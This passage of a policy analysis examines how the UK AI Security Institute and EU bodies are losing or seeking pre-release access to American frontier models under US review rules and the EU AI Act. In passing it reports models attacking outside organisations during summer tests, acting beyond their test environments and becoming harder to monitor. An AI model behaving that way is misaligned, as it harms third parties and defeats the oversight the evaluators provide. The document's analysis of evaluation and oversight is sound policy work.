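The official may only have meant that American agencies go first. If they finish before the launch, AISI can still test the model ahead of the public, and there is no contradiction. US-first review would then only delay AISI's access. This could well be what happened with Astra, although the public record doesn't show when American agencies finished testing it.

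It is less convincing for Mythos 5.1. On 1 September Anthropic and the US government were content for American organisations to use the model, but AISI still didn't have it more than three weeks later. A delay for testing should have ended by then, whereas a delay until Americans had secured their own systems could have lasted much longer. The second kind of delay also fits the official's stated aim and the restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American users. But such a delay has no obvious end, and in this case it seems to have lasted longer than the product did.

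Another possibility is that the two companies treated the same policy differently. Anthropic had more reason to be careful after the June order, since OpenAI had not been through anything like it. When officials rely on informal requests, each company has to guess what they will tolerate, and a company that has recently been punished will probably assume they will tolerate less.

Anthropic might also have had doubts about AISI itself after Mythos 5's attacks during the July tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most of its evaluation work only at the end of September. So when Mythos 5.1 came out, AISI had stopped running some of the tests it would most have wanted the model for.

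This can have been only part of the reason, because Anthropic also excluded every other foreign organisation. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, for example, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not receive Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had similar grounds for concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also acted outside the July tests, but OpenAI still gave AISI a version of Astra with the cyber classifiers off. In its launch announcement, Anthropic linked wider access to talks with the US government and did not mention any foreign tester's security.

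Finally, the official may have described a recent decision as if it were a long-standing policy. The June executive order had already provided for Americans to preview models first, on a voluntary basis, before the September decision, but it included no request for foreign institutes to wait. The New York Times reported that AISI published its findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it in April, which would have been very difficult if foreign testers had been waiting for Americans to secure their systems.

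The most likely explanation is that Anthropic, after its experience in June, would not send a model with reduced safeguards abroad unless Washington agreed. ONCD then asked both companies to hold back new models, and an official defended the request as settled policy. This explanation depends on when ONCD made its request, which the press reports don't establish. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. If ONCD had already asked both companies in August, OpenAI either ignored the request or received permission to share Astra, and uneven treatment is the better explanation.

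### The case for letting American agencies test first

A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in the systems of American hospitals, banks and government departments. If American agencies get access to the model first, they can look for those flaws and arrange repairs before anyone else can exploit them. The US government is responsible for those systems and has jurisdiction over the AI companies. A British government would probably want the same head start with a dangerous model built in Britain.

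Every additional organisation with access also creates another opportunity for theft, leaks or accidents. Suppose that *n* organisations can use a restricted model, and that each has the same independent probability *p* of a serious security failure before the model's general release. The probability of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1% and only two American agencies have the model, the total risk is about 0.2%, and adding AISI increases it by half, to 0.3%. If 100 American companies already have the model, the total risk is about 9.5%, and adding AISI raises it only to 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument is much stronger for the first days of testing than for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already released to some American organisations.

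AISI may be riskier than an ordinary company because it often works with safeguards switched off and deliberately pushes models to attack. If it were ten times as likely to fail as one of the 100 companies, adding it to them would raise the total risk from 9.5% to about 10.4%. The July incident makes this concern more than theoretical. British experts have also warned about the security of outside testing in general. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI says in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* that the risks, including exploitation by state-sponsored hackers, "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised".

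Some of the American resistance may have less to do with security. Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. According to The Next Web, McBride called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and dismissed any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years as "unserious". The October reversal counts against his view for now, although Narayan's warning about permanence is similar to it.

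Burnham's diplomacy makes this suspicion more plausible. In New York he called for a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Burnham has since promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Officials in Washington who value AISI's technical help may still dislike how Burnham wants to use its reputation.

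### The British reply

The British government's standard answer is that "these risks do not stop at national borders". The practical argument is that British and American organisations use much of the same software, so when AISI shows that a model can break into a common type of network, defenders in both countries can use the result. If only Americans get early warning, attackers who later obtain a similar model can target countries that have had less time to prepare.

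Delaying AISI could also make American systems less safe. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. AISI's earlier work led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair safeguards that protect American customers too. If AISI has to wait, CAISI, the smaller institute, does more of the early testing, and some flaws will probably remain in the product for longer.

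The two institutes could instead test a model at the same time. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Kimi K3 is an open-weight Chinese model, so neither government had a secret to protect. Joint testing would be harder with an unreleased American model, but AISI could agree to keep its findings confidential until American agencies had arranged repairs, which would protect the head start the White House wanted. There would still be a risk of a leak from AISI itself. The institute has tightened its security since July, with support from the NCSC, but acknowledges that it still has work to do.

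Long delays are especially harmful at the current pace of releases. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that. An institute that had to wait three months for each model would always be testing one the company had already replaced. In December AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow.

Some critics of the White House did not want to go back to the old arrangement either. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A legal duty would have made it harder for Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative. It would have been less useful against the White House, because Anthropic would have had to choose between British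 law and the US government's wishes.

The security argument justifies a short head start for American agencies, but not an open-ended wait, particularly once American companies are using the model. A published limit of two weeks, for example, would have let those agencies test first and begin the most urgent repairs. AISI could still have tested each model before its release if the developer finished it about a month earlier.

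## How can access weaken without a ban?

The October reversal removed one request, but a foreign institute can lose much of its early access without any request or order. An indifferent administration designs its reviews for American purposes and leaves foreign evaluators whatever time remains. AISI could end up with the same two days of testing under a hostile administration that tries to keep models away from them, but an indifferent official may change the timetable if someone from London asks, and a hostile one probably won't.

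METR and other private American evaluators also depend on developers for early access, so comparing their access with AISI's can help explain a delay. If METR and AISI both have to wait while US agencies test a model, the review process is probably the cause. If METR has the model and AISI doesn't, someone has probably decided to treat foreign evaluators differently. Mythos 5.1 fits the second pattern, since comparable American organisations reportedly had it before the launch. But the comparison can't show whether Anthropic or the US government made that decision.

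### Waiting behind American agencies

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can let US agencies test a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0, the agencies take the full 30 days, and AISI has to wait for them. If the American review ends on day *q* and the public release comes on day *r*, the number of days left for AISI is:

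*w* = max(0, *r* − *q*)

The table applies this to three release dates. It also shows a shorter American review and an arrangement in which AISI starts on the same day as the Americans.

| Public release | Days for AISI after a 30-day US review | Days for AISI after a 14-day US review | Days for AISI if both start on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Day 37 | 7 | 23 | 37 |
| Day 45 | 15 | 31 | 45 |

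According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, which would have left AISI no time with a finished model unless the developer held it for more than three months. Some industry officials wanted a limit of 14 days.

Seven days is enough for three consecutive runs of the length GPT-6 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, and fifteen days is enough for eight. If a 30-day American review came first, the developer would have to delay release until about day 58 to give AISI the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate.

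If AISI has to wait until the American government has finished testing, each day it spends on its own tests delays the sale of a finished product. British testing need not delay the launch at all if both governments test at the same time. A developer that releases on day 30 may therefore have no objection to AISI and simply want to avoid losing sales.

Leaked details of the testing framework the White House wrote under the order suggest the problem could be worse in practice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This lets the agencies test nearly the same product customers will use, but it puts their review in the last weeks before launch, when AISI usually does its own work. The developer would also have to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log who uses it and limit access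 by its own employees. A company restricting its own engineers would probably want American consent before letting testers in London use the model. These details come from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings, and none of them described a ban on foreign testers.

The agencies may also finish early, and a developer can decline to take part. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra only days before its release in November, which could mean that AISI had to wait for the Americans or that OpenAI finished the model late. To tell which, outsiders would need to know when each government's testers started. AISI published its dates for that model, but the American agencies are not known to have published theirs. If they did, outsiders could detect a queue over several releases, because AISI's testing periods would shrink whenever the American reviews took longer. Without those dates, the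 best available sign of a queue is a series of AISI reports that contain only interim results or that cover American models AISI received in the last week before launch.

### A weak American counterpart

AISI's natural partner in Washington is CAISI, now called CAISSI, which lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns took the job in April and left within days. The White House had discovered that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

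Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that an official explained that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. That may be true, but the centre still had no permanent director in November, when Arvind Raman, who runs its parent agency NIST, was doing both jobs.

The centre's $10 million budget has not grown with its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as building the benchmarks. At least one large developer, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

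The centre has also become much less open. It had published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but disclosed little about its methods, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports, the Associated Press reported.

The halt was not quite total. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the American company Scale AI developed with the centre and published in October. The questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. The research is useful, but it comes from a company and doesn't replace a government assessment of a particular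 new model.

The American centre's temporary leadership makes joint testing with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) harder. Someone at the centre has to agree to a joint test, assign staff to it and approve the results. Raman, the acting director, has less time for this because of also running a large agency, and a new permanent director might want to renegotiate whatever Raman agrees to. If the centre won't publish, AISI has to leave the centre's evidence out of its own report or keep the joint findings private. The two institutes were still working together in the summer, when they assessed Kimi K3.

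The centre's new ties to the White House create a more specific problem for AISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. The Associated Press describes a looser arrangement in November, in which officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, so it isn't clear how much of the plan went ahead.

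Cairncross runs ONCD, the office that reportedly asked developers in September to hold models back from AISI. If the plan goes ahead, some of the Americans best placed to arrange a joint test will report to him, and they could hesitate to propose one even if he never forbids it.

Some of the centre's critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Others told Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit, because independence hasn't given the centre much influence. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate repairs to software flaws that AI can find, and left the centre off its list of participants. An institute with direct access to Kratsios and Cairncross might at least be included in such programmes,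 and it could get quick answers when a review is delaying a launch.

A stronger American centre could finish its reviews sooner and leave Britain's AISI more time, but developers would also need AISI less.

Staff shortages could also lengthen the queue. Suppose the American agencies can examine two models at a time and spend 30 days on each. If four arrive together, the last two will be ready only after 60 days. This workload is plausible, since American developers announced or released major models on four separate dates in September 2026. A company may be reluctant to launch a model, or to send it to London, while officials say they haven't finished, even though the order provides for at most 30 days of access.

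The centre's weakness will slow a review less if other agencies do more of the testing. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of designing the framework, and requires them only to consult NIST. If the NSA does most of the testing, a review could be quick even with a weak centre, but the centre, which is AISI's usual partner, would have little say in when the review ended.

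Outsiders can follow the centre's condition more easily than the queue. They can see whether it gets a permanent director and a larger budget, and whether Congress makes it permanent, as the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte has proposed. They can also see whether it resumes publishing assessments under its own name. A joint report with AISI on a closed American model would be the best evidence of recovery, because it would require cooperation from the developer and both governments.

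### Pressure on developers

A developer may stop sharing models before anyone asks it to if it fears its own government. Anthropic had reason to fear its government from early 2026, when the administration declared it a supply-chain risk. The designation was still in force about two months later when, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get round it and use Anthropic's new models.

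That dispute wasn't about foreign testers and didn't immediately affect them. Anthropic gave AISI the first Mythos model in April, after the designation, and AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch in June. Pressure on a developer therefore doesn't automatically reduce foreign access. Anthropic became more cautious only after the Commerce Department's June letter, which was about foreigners using its models.

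The government approached OpenAI differently. In June, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to only a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but that he hoped to launch GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

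OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government had intervened because the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos, and that OpenAI had been working with officials since before the June letter. On this account the request was a precaution, perhaps a sensible one, but for a time it let the government decide who could use the model. It isn't publicly known whether AISI was one of the approved partners. If it wasn't, OpenAI would have had to withhold the model from AISI until the general release, even if nobody in Washington had thought about Britain.

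By July the government was reportedly also involved in choosing partners for existing programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic now needed explicit government approval for its list of partners in Project Glasswing, as did OpenAI for its similar programme, Daybreak. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

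Both accounts may be accurate. No published rule punishes a company for declining, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic in June may not feel free to decline. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that month, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that the order's review periods and partner lists could become requirements in practice.

These lists are mainly for defenders, and AISI is a tester, so a company could treat it separately. But once officials review the names, the company may have to justify every foreign organisation on a list. The company's easiest option is to propose American partners first and raise the others later. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 read much like this. A company can therefore put off proposing AISI even if no official has rejected it.

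The evidence that pressure has this effect is mixed, since OpenAI still gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra after the GPT-5.6 restriction.

Launch announcements provide some clues, because they often name the outside evaluators that had a model early. One company may drop AISI for its own reasons, but if several drop it within a few weeks and keep their American testers, the US government is the likelier cause. Another sign would be a company giving AISI only the finished product, with every filter on, while giving American testers versions with the safeguards removed. Developers rarely publish that much detail, but AISI could report which version it had, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

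### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline and then declined to publish it. The framework isn't classified, but the tests and the threshold that determine which models it covers are. The Next Web quotes an official as saying that unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and the administration is not known to have released it since.

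Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk. It excludes open-weight models, so it doesn't cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" is clearly defined, and that various officials will run the reviews instead of a single agency. The companies' part in writing the framework is also uncertain. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the companies had yet to see the details on the morning of the 4 August briefing. They may have seen an early draft but not the final version.

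Nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Britain did not respond. American officials may have told British officials the answer privately.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Models can learn the answers to widely circulated questions, which makes their scores meaningless, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker decide what to look for. Scale AI kept its chemistry questions unpublished for the first reason. But neither reason applies to the length of a review, the name of the agency that decides when it is over, or the rule for choosing partners, all of which the government could publish without revealing any test questions.

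Secrecy about these rules weakens AISI's position in a dispute. If a developer tells AISI that a model isn't ready to share, the model may be unfinished, the American review may have overrun, or the company may be using the review as an excuse. AISI has no published timetable to check this against, and a British minister can't complain that Washington broke a rule he hasn't seen. An official can also describe a new restriction as long-standing policy, as one did in September, with little risk of being contradicted.

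Criticism has come from people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, described it as a "de facto licensing regime". The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* points out that the public can't judge whether the government's benchmarks are any good.

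Secret rules are hard to observe, but their effects can be visible. Companies may give different reasons for the same delay, or a minister may be unable to tell Parliament when AISI will get a model. Britain's refusal to list the models it has received makes such signs harder to spot. The new Congress may provide better evidence. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill to give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency, has already objected to burying that oversight "inside the national security apparatus". A committee that obtained the framework could establish whether it mentions foreign governments.

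### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October, American policy has also depended on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for the technology. The force's chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton on fraud, crime and interference by foreign states.

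The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the standards that advanced models should meet, so its report is due in early or mid-February 2027. The Force's reported charter also proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). AISI has worked on all three, but no published account of the Force's work describes a role for it or any other foreign institute.

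The Force has so far concentrated on the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September. CNA (2026) reports that the Force's members met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

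These auditors could do good work, and they will probably see more inside the companies than AISI does. But Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn has asked what role remains for government testers if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outsiders. He was asking about the American centre, but the question applies at least as much to a British one. A developer with a private auditor and an American government review can tell customers that two outside bodies have examined its model. AISI would then have to persuade the developer that a third examination is worth delaying the launch.

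## Can the European Union demand access by law?

The European Union can legally demand access to a frontier model that is on sale in Europe, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Its power over unreleased models is much weaker. The AI Act exempts most models while their developers are testing them, and a model that a company offers only to American organisations may never come under the Act. The EU has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but there was no public sign that it had made either company hand over a model for testing.

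### What the Act allows

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act through its AI Office. The rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission explains in its guidance. Before 2 August the office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

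Under Article 91 of the Act, as published by the Commission, the Commission can request the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for false or misleading answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

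A more detailed regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and tools for inspecting and altering the model's state while it is in use. It can also ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. No developer is known to have given AISI anything close to this level of access.

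The regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but people who have tested frontier models have often done so under an agreement with the developer, so the Commission may have to choose between experienced experts and independent ones.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict sales of a model or withdraw it, and can make a developer's promises to reduce a risk legally binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

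A developer that refuses access faces a fine under *Article 101*. If *T* is its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the maximum is:

*F* = max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million)

The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the maximum fine for the large American developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The formula uses last year's turnover, and AI companies' revenue can grow very fast. If turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1% of the company's current annual turnover. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

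### The Code of Practice

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. That summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign, but the Act's legal duties still apply to both companies.

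The Code asks signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for companies that look for suitable evaluators and can't find any. The company chooses the evaluators, so OpenAI could meet this commitment with METR and other American organisations, without giving any European institute access to the model.

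Signatories also agree to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they place the model on the EU market. The report can't replace testing, and the full version may arrive after European customers have started using the model, because in some cases signatories can send a short interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

Article 52 of the Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ calculations during training. Developers plan such large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model months before its release, but it has no right to test the model at that point.

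### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Pre-deployment access normally happens in this period. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts a company's testing outside the Act.

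Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 52 gives this view some support, since a duty to notify the Commission during training would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models until their release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also support it, because they treat everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model, even versions made after the first release. If a company sells one version in Europe, the AI Office could argue that an unreleased successor from the same training run is already covered.

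This argument could matter a lot, because companies now release several versions of a model within a few months. But the guidelines only describe how the Commission reads the law, and a court could disagree. The argument also doesn't apply to the first version of a new model, which evaluators probably most want to see early.

The Commission has a much stronger legal case for requesting information than for demanding an unreleased model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell powerful models in Europe and have to manage the risks of those models. The AI Office can ask them how they contain models during tests, since a weakness in containment could also affect the products on sale.

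### Models that stay in the United States

The Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. This applies whether or not the customer pays. But a company that supplies a model only to organisations in the United States has not supplied it on the EU market, so the AI Office would struggle to demand access.

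Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 looks like such a case, but Anthropic put its companion, Fable 5.1, on general sale. If the two share one underlying model, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did, and Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Europe, the AI Office could argue that the underlying model was on the EU market under the name Fable. It could then ask for the same access as Anthropic's employees, presumably including versions with fewer safeguards. The Commission is not known to have tried this.

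| Status of the American model | Can the AI Office demand access? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| New model in training or internal testing | Probably not | Exemption for research and development |
| Unreleased version of a model on sale in the EU | Possibly | Depends on the Commission's own guidelines |
| Offered only to US organisations | Probably not | No supply on the EU market |
| US-only version of a model sold in the EU under another name | Possibly | No court has considered it |
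| On sale in the EU | Yes | Delay, and US export law if the Commission wants the weights |

The exemption for American-only models is awkward for the EU because the US government can use it. If the White House persuades a developer to keep a model in the United States for three months, the AI Act does not apply to the model during that time, and the developer breaks no European law by agreeing.

### When US law forbids what EU law demands

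Suppose the AI Office requests the weights of a model that Anthropic sells in Europe, and the US Commerce Department then tells Anthropic that it needs a licence to send them to any foreigner. Anthropic would risk a fine in Europe if it refused the request, and prosecution in the United States if it sent the weights without a licence.

The articles on access and fines contain no exception for a company whose own government forbids it to comply. Anthropic could still argue for a smaller fine, since fines must be proportionate and take account of how serious the breach was. A judge would probably have some sympathy for a company that faced criminal penalties at home. No court is known to have ruled on such a conflict under the AI Act, so it isn't clear how much that sympathy would help the company.

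If EU and American orders conflicted, the company would most likely obey Washington. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its turnover in the EU and 50% outside the United States. The EU could fine it up to 3% of turnover and, in the worst case, shut it out of the European market, which would lose it the 20%. Under an American order like the one in June, it could lose the full 50%, including its European sales, and its managers could face charges. The sales shares are invented, but the American threat will be larger for any developer with substantial sales in other foreign countries.

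If the United States banned all foreign use of the model, an EU threat to take it off the European market would also be pointless, because the model would already be unavailable there.

The conflict is less serious if the AI Office asks for less access. American export law applies more easily to model weights than to prompts, so Washington can most easily block the broad access that the EU's implementing regulation allows. An evaluation through an interface might go ahead without conflict, though it would miss some of what evaluators could learn from the weights.

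The Commission could also appoint American experts to examine the weights at the developer's offices. The regulation sets conditions on experts' independence and security but not on their nationality. The weights themselves would not be exported, since they would stay in California and no foreigner would see them. The experts would still have to send their findings to Brussels, and Commerce could object if the findings contained enough technical detail.

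### Five months of talks over Mythos

The EU began seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026, before the Commission had any power to demand it. In late May, after weeks of talks and a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June.

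Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that ENISA was to join Project Glasswing. The offer was therefore for cyber defence and would not have made the AI Office an evaluator of the model.

The two sides had not settled the terms. Info.sk reported that one sensitive point was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. Eleven days after the Commission confirmed the offer, the Commerce Department's letter barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the offer led to no access for the time being.

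The EU negotiated for about five months before ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, and by then the model was out of date. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it. He also said that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier.

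The US government caused only part of this delay. Its June order was brief, although foreign access to Mythos 5 remained uncertain after it ended. Business Standard describes months of "wrangling over the type and scope" of ENISA's access, and that wrangling began before the order. An agreement in May might have given ENISA at least a few days with the first Mythos model, and perhaps longer, since the June letter named only that model's successors.

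The Commission's new legal powers may have helped at the end, since they took effect about five weeks before ENISA received the model. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the law. OpenAI seems to have provided access more quickly. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 11 September that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release eight days earlier. That report, even if correct, does not show that ENISA had access before release.

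### The first use of the new powers

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the first requests must have been sent earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

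The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. If the companies answer fully, the AI Office could learn more about the terms of AISI's access than ministers have told the British Parliament.

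Lawyers disagree somewhat about how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and Article 91 obliges a developer to supply the information. But Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a first request risks a fine only after the Commission sends another. The Commission appears to have used its power less firmly than it could have.

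In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had attacked outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found them insufficient before it sent its formal requests. This could matter because insufficient information is one of the grounds for an Article 92 evaluation.

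The AI Office had not publicly taken that step by late November. It had sent the two companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects on the EU, the changes the companies had made since, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The letter urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. The AI Office may have carried out an evaluation without announcing it, but the letter suggests that people who follow the Act closely did not know of one.

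Three months of questions is not unusual for a regulator, and the AI Office is still building its capacity. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the EU announced 38 additional staff for the office in the summer. The EU has since appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. But Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days, so an investigation that takes three months to get from the first letter to a second round of questions can still be under way when the model is replaced. The AI Office could save time by opening an evaluation on the ground of systemic risk, which does not require it to find a company's documents insufficient first.

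### American trade threats

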